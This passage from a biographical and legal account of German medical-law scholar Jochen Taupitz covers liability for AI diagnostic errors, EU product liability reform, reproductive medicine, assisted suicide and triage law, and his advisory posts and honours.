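Mühlböck and Taupitz (2021) then devoted 40 pages to harm caused by AI in *Haftung für Schäden durch KI in der Medizin*. For example, a program analyses a woman's mammogram and reports nothing suspicious, and the radiologist agrees. A year later, another physician finds an advanced tumour that was already in the image.

Her first claim is against the radiologist, who has to pay only if at fault. The radiologist is at fault if a careful colleague would have seen the tumour, or if the radiologist relied on the program without learning how to use it or checking its result. But ZEKO concluded that the physician is not liable if the system was certified and even a careful radiologist could not have noticed the error. It expected such errors to become harder to notice as systems become more automated. The stricter duty to check opaque software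 may therefore give patients little protection when they most need it, because a careful check will often reveal nothing.

The patient generally has to prove that the physician made a mistake and that earlier treatment would have spared her some of the harm. If the mistake was gross, the court presumes it caused the harm. Under the Civil Code, the court also presumes a mistake when the harm comes from a risk that the physician fully controlled. Katzenmeier thinks this second presumption doesn't apply to autonomous systems, since nobody fully controls what they do in a particular case, though some lawyers disagree.

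The hospital is liable if it chose an unsuitable system, neglected its maintenance or failed to train its staff. If it did none of this, the patient could argue that the program was a kind of assistant. A hospital that has a contract with a patient is liable for the fault of the people it employs to treat her, and some scholars want to extend this rule to software. Katzenmeier rejects the extension, citing Mühlböck and Taupitz in support. Software has no legal personality and cannot be at fault.

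Tort law has a different rule for assistants, which requires only that the assistant acted unlawfully. Katzenmeier believes that a program can do that without being conscious or blameworthy. He also rejects the view that the program is merely the user's tool, and wants courts to assess its errors in the situation in which it "decided". His position differs greatly from ZEKO's footnote, and it suggests that lawyers don't need a theory of machine consciousness. But it helps the patient little under present law, because the hospital escapes liability if it proves that it selected and supervised its assistant carefully, which it usually can with an autonomous system.

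The patient's remaining option is to sue the manufacturer. Under the existing Product Liability Act, she must prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. One missed tumour does not show a defect, because every learning system makes some errors. A court would need a standard for how many errors are too many. Katzenmeier considers comparing the program with similar AI systems, since a comparison with a careful human hardly works. The patient's expert would then have to find the flaw in the algorithm or the training data, possibly in a program that exchanges data with several others. Lawyers also disagree on whether the act covers software supplied without a physical carrier.

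The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the program was free of defects when it came onto the market, or that science at the time could not have revealed the defect. Many lawyers conclude that these defences cover the unpredictable behaviour of a learning system. Katzenmeier lists Mühlböck and Taupitz among the critics of this view. Their doubt seems justified, because a company that sells a system designed to behave unpredictably knows about that risk from the start.

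She can also claim under general tort law, which requires the manufacturer to monitor its product after the sale and to warn users or recall it if necessary. In such a claim, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. It meets this burden if it could neither foresee nor avoid the error.

The woman may therefore have a real injury that nobody has to pay for. Katzenmeier cites Mühlböck and Taupitz among the scholars who see a "liability gap" here, a term he considers misleading. He argues that liability law is meant to determine when one person has a good enough reason to pay for another's loss, not to compensate every loss. Without such a reason, the injured person bears the loss. He is right that a gap in compensation is not automatically a flaw in the law. But the patient in the example may lose even when there was a defect, because she cannot find it, and Katzenmeier also wants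 to change that.

The proposals differ mainly in what patients would no longer have to prove. In 2022 the lawyers' congress for which Taupitz had written his report in 2000 voted for strict liability, under which a company would pay whenever the typical risk of an autonomous system led to harm, even without a defect. Katzenmeier fears that this would deter innovation. He would keep the requirement of a defect but make the manufacturer prove that there was none, and would make it easier for patients to prove causation. He would also abolish hospitals' defence of careful selection and supervision, which would bring them close to strict liability. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministries, also rejected new strict liability and preferred to change the rules of evidence. It reasoned that AI makes the causes of harm harder to establish more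 than it makes harm more likely.

Another possibility is an insurance scheme or a fund that pays injured patients regardless of fault. Its main advantage, for which Katzenmeier cites Mühlböck and Taupitz, is that patients would no longer have to prove who caused the harm, though noting this advantage does not amount to recommending the scheme. Katzenmeier objects that nobody has settled who would finance it, and that manufacturers and hospitals might take less care if a common fund paid for their mistakes.

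### The law in December 2026

The EU has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and improves the patient's position against the manufacturer. If she can make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. This is less than the full reversal Katzenmeier wanted. She would still need some reason to think that a defect made the system miss her tumour, because even a sound system misses some.

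Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The German government chose to do so by modernizing the Product Liability Act. Van Hövell (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, was still discussing the government's draft in a lecture on 23 June. The directive applies only to products that come onto the market after the deadline. For programs that hospitals bought earlier, patients will generally have to rely on the old rules and will face the same problems of proof as before.

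The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have done little for the woman with the missed tumour. As the think tank cep explained, it was limited to liability for fault and did not apply where AI had merely supplied information for a decision. That exception would have covered a radiologist who follows ZEKO's rule and always makes the final decision. Claims against physicians and hospitals therefore still depend on fault, as they did when Mühlböck and Taupitz wrote their article.

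## Expert commissions, academies, reform proposals and honours

Lawmakers also asked Taupitz for advice, usually as an individual expert rather than as a representative of an association. His curriculum vitae lists nine appearances before committees and commissions of the Bundestag between 1998 and 2021, and one before the state parliament of Hesse.

### Sixty minutes before a committee

Taupitz was among the experts at a Bundestag committee hearing on 27 January 2021 about a Free Democrat bill to legalize egg donation, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 134. Sitzung* (2021). Committees usually hold a hearing on a bill before recommending how the full parliament should vote. Experts can submit written statements and then answer deputies' questions. This hearing lasted an hour, with 21 minutes for the Christian Democrats, 13 for the Social Democrats, and six each for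 the Greens and the Left. Deputies choose which experts to question, and they tend to choose those whose answers support their position. In their opening turn, the Christian Democrats questioned six experts, five of whom opposed the bill.

Taupitz had somewhat more success at a health committee hearing in October 2016. The committee was discussing drug trials on people who can no longer consent, such as patients with advanced dementia, when the trials may help later patients but not the participants. Taupitz had argued for such trials in a biotechnology magazine that year, while opponents feared that researchers would use defenceless people for the benefit of others. In November parliament partly adopted his position, allowing the trials only if participants had agreed in writing while they still could, after a physician had explained what was involved. This written consent resembles the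 advance directives he had examined for the lawyers' congress in 2000.

### A statute for reproductive medicine

For more than a decade Taupitz worked on proposals for a modern statute on reproductive medicine. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 is a criminal law that prohibits certain acts by physicians but settles little about who a child's parents are or what the child may later find out. Taupitz joined a Leopoldina group on the subject in November 2012 and became its spokesman in March 2017. He led the drafting of its statement, which the academy presented in Berlin in June 2019.

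Leopoldina's summary, *Reproductive medicine in Germany* (2019), begins by placing the burden of justification on the state. People do not have to explain why they want medical help to have a child, and the state can justify stopping them only by citing other people's rights or another constitutional value. The group then applied this test to several prohibitions.

German physicians may use donated sperm but not donated eggs. The legislature banned egg donation in 1990 because it feared that a child would suffer from having one genetic mother and another who gave birth. The group replied that children from donated eggs develop much like other children conceived in the laboratory, and recommended lifting the ban. It also wanted to let physicians create several embryos, choose the one most likely to develop and transfer only that one. The act forbids this selection, although transferring a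 single embryo would reduce the number of twins and triplets, whose births are riskier for mother and children. The group found the ban on selection hard to reconcile with the fact that German law permits the contraceptive coil and, since 2011, genetic tests on embryos.

For those tests, the group proposed abolishing the ethics committees that parliament had made compulsory eight years earlier. The regional committees decided similar cases differently, and the group preferred to leave the choice to the patient and her physician after an offer of counselling. It could not agree on whether to permit surrogacy. But it asked that German couples be the legal parents of children whom surrogates abroad had borne for them, and that medical and psychosocial counselling on surrogacy in Germany not be a crime.

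Critics objected to both the statement's conclusions and the group's membership. Achtelik, in *Lobby für Liberalisierung*, an article for a magazine critical of genetic technology, pointed out that three of the group's 20 members held senior posts at fertility clinics, and that a feminist philosopher with a more sceptical view had left years before. She also accused Taupitz of playing down the dangers of egg donation in his opening speech while describing those of multiple pregnancy as enormous. An association of people conceived with donor sperm complained that the statement reflected the views of would-be parents and their physicians, and did not take the difficulties of donor-conceived people seriously. The politicians at the launch agreed that the act needed revision but were in no hurry to decide how to revise it.

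Achtelik's best argument is that egg donation, unlike sperm donation, requires the donor to take hormones and undergo a surgical procedure. The academy compared the recipients instead. An infertile man can start a family with another man's sperm, but a woman who has lost her eggs to cancer can't do so with another woman's eggs. This comparison shows how the ban disadvantages such women, but it doesn't settle whether a third person should bear a medical risk to remove that disadvantage.

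At the 2021 hearing, the Catholic ethicist Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl conceded that treating the two kinds of donation differently was inconsistent. He still opposed the bill, arguing that even a modest allowance could tempt women short of money. The sociologist Susanne Schultz added that few women come forward in Austria, where donors receive only their expenses. Any law that permits egg donation therefore has to pay donors fairly without making money their reason for donating. The Free Democrats' bill did not become law.

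Four months after the hearing, the Leopoldina and the union of German academies published a second statement, this time on research with embryos. Taupitz was one of the working group's two spokespersons and also argued for its proposal under his own name. In *Striving to find an appropriate way to handle human embryos*, Taupitz and Wiesemann (2021) wrote that a new debate on such research was long overdue. They expected the research to improve fertility treatment and help prevent premature births. Many embryos are left over because couples already have the children they wanted. The Leopoldina explained that couples can discard these embryos or give them to another couple, but cannot donate them to science.

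Anyone who thinks an embryo deserves full protection from fertilization onward will answer that letting it die is different from destroying it in an experiment. The academies' proposal depends on rejecting that view, or at least on not imposing it on couples who do not share it. The academies limited the proposal to early embryos that physicians had created for a pregnancy and that had no other use, which avoids the harder question of whether researchers may create embryos for research. The proposal did not persuade parliament to lift the ban.

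Reform looked more likely at the end of 2021, when the new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats promised to permit the transfer of a single selected embryo, as the 2019 statement had recommended, and to have a commission examine egg donation and unpaid surrogacy. Three ministers appointed that commission in March 2023, and Taupitz was one of nine members of its second working group. Claudia Wiesemann, his co-author in 2021, was one of the group's two coordinators.

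The Kommission zur reproduktiven Selbstbestimmung und Fortpflanzungsmedizin reported in April 2024. Taupitz's group unanimously concluded that the 1990 argument against egg donation was no longer convincing and that parliament could legalize it. Parliament could restrict donation to eggs that a woman had stored or had removed for her own treatment, or also allow women to have eggs removed solely for someone else. In the second case, the group wanted insurance for the donor and a payment that reflected the physical and mental strain as well as her expenses. It thought it would be unfair to ask donors to be selfless while clinics made a profit. It added that parliament could also keep the ban if it gave good reasons.

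The group was even more cautious about surrogacy. It said parliament could keep the prohibition because even unpaid arrangements are open to abuse. If parliament chose to allow surrogacy, only non-profit organizations should arrange it, the surrogate should already have had a child, and for a short time after the birth she should be able to change her mind and keep the baby.

The 2019 statement had said that egg donation should be legal, but the commission said only that it could be, which left politicians free to do nothing. When deputies of the far-right AfD asked the next government about the commission's "recommendations to legalize", it replied that the commission had not expressly recommended legalization (Bundesregierung, 2025). The government also said that it had reached no common position on the report, had taken no follow-up steps and planned no study of the likely effects. The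 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats did not mention either practice.

Taupitz, Heribert Kentenich and Ulrich Hilland published an article on that agreement in 2025, subtitled "Die Hoffnung stirbt zuletzt" (hope dies last). In 2022 the three had written about the plans of the previous coalition, which had since collapsed. In August 2026 the justice ministry produced a draft reform of the law on parents and children. Two medical societies, the DGGG and the DGRM, welcomed the draft's attention to children's right to know their origins in their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme* (2026), but asked for clearer rules for families formed with donated sperm, eggs or embryos.

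### Assisted suicide

Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so for a long time assisting it was not a crime either, as long as the person acted freely and took the last step alone. Physicians could still lose the right to practise, depending partly on where they worked. In 2011 the German Medical Association added a ban on assisting suicide to its model professional code, but only some of the regional chambers adopted it.

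In August 2014 Taupitz published a bill with the palliative care physician Gian Domenico Borasio and the medical ethicists Ralf Jox and Urban Wiesing. It would have made assisting a suicide a crime, with exceptions for relatives and other people close to the person, and for physicians who followed a set procedure. The patient had to be a terminally ill adult living in Germany with a limited time to live. The physician had to be sure that the request was voluntary and well considered, and had to explain the alternatives, including palliative care. A second, independent physician had to examine the patient, and at least ten days had to pass between the request and the help. No physician would have had to take part.

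The authors hoped to shut out private suicide-assistance associations while giving dying patients a physician they could talk to openly. Opponents feared that once physicians offered this help, old and sick people would feel they ought to accept it to spare their families. A waiting period and a second opinion offer some protection against pressure from relatives, but much less against a patient's own sense of being a burden. Many criminal lawyers, by contrast, found the proposal too restrictive. In spring 2015 more than 140 professors signed a declaration against any new criminal offence in this area, arguing that it made little sense to punish someone for helping with a lawful act.

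In November 2015 parliament passed a different ban, a new section 217 of the Criminal Code. It made assisting suicide "in a businesslike manner" punishable by up to three years in prison, which meant assisting with the intention of doing it again, whether or not for money. The deputies were targeting the associations, but the wording could also cover a palliative care physician who was prepared to help more than one patient. In 2016 Taupitz wrote an article on the act whose title described it as self-contradictory.

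The Federal Constitutional Court struck the section down on 26 February 2020, holding that the right to a self-determined death includes the freedom to seek help from others who are willing to give it. The ruling vindicated the critics of the 2015 act, but it went much further than Taupitz and his co-authors had. The court said that this right exists at every stage of life and that the state may not make it depend on an incurable illness, so the central condition of their 2014 bill would also have failed. The bill's procedural conditions fit the ruling better, because the court expressly allowed duties to inform and waiting periods.

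The four authors published a second edition of their book the same year. In 2021 Taupitz signed an 11-page discussion paper on new rules for assisted suicide, published by the Leopoldina, with the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier, the psychiatrist Katharina Domschke, the cancer specialist Michael Hallek and others. That May the national congress of physicians deleted the ban from the model code. But in July 2023 the Bundestag voted down both bills that would have regulated assisted suicide. Physicians may now help, but there is no statutory procedure for establishing that a patient is acting freely, the issue the 2014 bill had addressed in most detail.

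### Who gets the ventilator

In March 2020, when hospitals in northern Italy were running out of ventilators, Germany had no statute on which patients physicians should treat first in such a shortage. Several medical societies quickly recommended choosing the patients most likely to survive. The German Ethics Council, which Taupitz had left four years earlier, supported leaving the criteria to the profession because it believed the state must not rank human lives.

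Taupitz disagreed. In 2020 he wrote about the lack of rules in the physicians' weekly *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, discussed the allocation of scarce treatment at length in a medical law journal, and titled a June article "Der Gesetzgeber darf sich nicht verstecken" (the legislature must not hide). There is a good case for his view, since a medical society has no authority to decide whose life a physician may give up, and its recommendations do not protect the physician from prosecution. The Constitutional Court had used a similar argument in its 1972 decision on medical specialists.

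Nine people with disabilities and chronic illnesses brought the question to the court because they feared that physicians would take a disability as a sign of poor prospects. On 16 December 2021 the court held that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people from this. It did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, provided that physicians did not consider life expectancy or quality of life. Taupitz responded in 2022 with an article that asked whether the decision would effectively protect against such disadvantages.

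Parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. It allowed physicians to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival when deciding whom to treat. Two experienced specialists had to agree on the decision, and if a patient had a disability, they had to consult someone who knew about that disability. The section forbade physicians to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

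That last rule drew the strongest criticism. A summary of a 2024 article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argued that it made all the others practically irrelevant. When intensive care units run short, their beds are already occupied, so the criteria would apply only when several new patients competed for a free one. Otherwise, whoever arrived first would keep the bed. But without the rule, patients with poorer prospects, including some disabled people, would have to fear losing life-sustaining treatment.

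Fourteen physicians challenged section 5c with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organizations, they saw it as an unacceptable restriction of their professional freedom. The court declared the section void in a decision of 23 September 2025 because the federation had no power to enact it. The federation is allowed to pass laws to fight a pandemic, but these rules dealt with its consequences by regulating how physicians work, which is a matter for the states.

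The court did not rule on whether the criteria themselves were right. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the states to agree quickly on uniform protection. Taupitz's 2020 demand that the legislature not avoid the issue now applies to sixteen state parliaments, each of which can delay until the others act.

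### Pandemic law and dangerous research

From September 2021 to June 2022 Taupitz sat on the expert commission that parliament and the government had set up to evaluate Germany's emergency pandemic law. The government had proposed him. The commission found that Germany had collected too little data to judge what many measures had achieved. It also seriously doubted that the health minister's power to depart from statutes by decree was constitutional.

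He spent much longer on the problem of research that others could misuse. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. This helped scientists understand how a pandemic might begin, but someone might also have used it to start one. Taupitz joined a working group of the Leopoldina and the German Research Foundation on such cases in March 2013, and he sat on the joint committee that followed it from October 2014 to March 2024.

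His publication list names him as a contributor to two 2014 texts on the subject, which reached different conclusions. The Leopoldina and the foundation relied mainly on self-regulation, with ethics committees at research institutions advising scientists on risky projects. The German Ethics Council wanted a statute requiring scientists to consult a national commission before starting particularly dangerous work in the life sciences. German institutions later set up local committees, but parliament did not pass such a statute.

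### Seats on company boards

Taupitz also advised companies that make drugs, laboratory products or medical software. His curriculum vitae gives these posts:

| Company | Body | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Schering, later Bayer Schering | Pharmacogenetic Advisory Board | July 2002 to 2010 |
| CompuGroup Medical | Medical Advisory Board | November 2010 to end of 2024 |
| Merck KGaA | Bioethics Advisory Panel, renamed in 2021 | March 2011 to end of 2025 |
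| Merck KGaA | Stem Cell Research Overview Committee | May 2013 to end of 2025 |
| Grünenthal | Ethics Advisory Council | August 2019 to November 2021 |

Most of these periods overlap with his public posts. He was advising CompuGroup Medical, which sells software to medical practices and hospitals, when the Central Ethics Commission, which he chaired, issued its statement on clinical software. The overlap is not evidence that a company influenced his advice.

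### Academies and honours

Academies elect members for scholarly achievement, normally for life. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, based in Salzburg, admitted Taupitz to its class for social sciences, law and economics in March 2007. He became a member of the Leopoldina in November 2010, after serving in its groups on stem cells and synthetic biology. In September 2015 he joined the Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy whose members elect new ones.

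Taupitz received his first major award, the Deutscher Arzt Recht Preis, a prize in law and medicine, in March 2003. In November 2018 he received the Cross of Merit on Ribbon, one of the lower grades of the Order of Merit, which the federal president awards for service to the country. The German medical profession gave him its medal of honour, the Ehrenzeichen der deutschen Ärzteschaft, on 2 November 2022 for his services to it. He was in his last weeks as chair of the profession's ethics commission at the time, and had been a member for 27 years.
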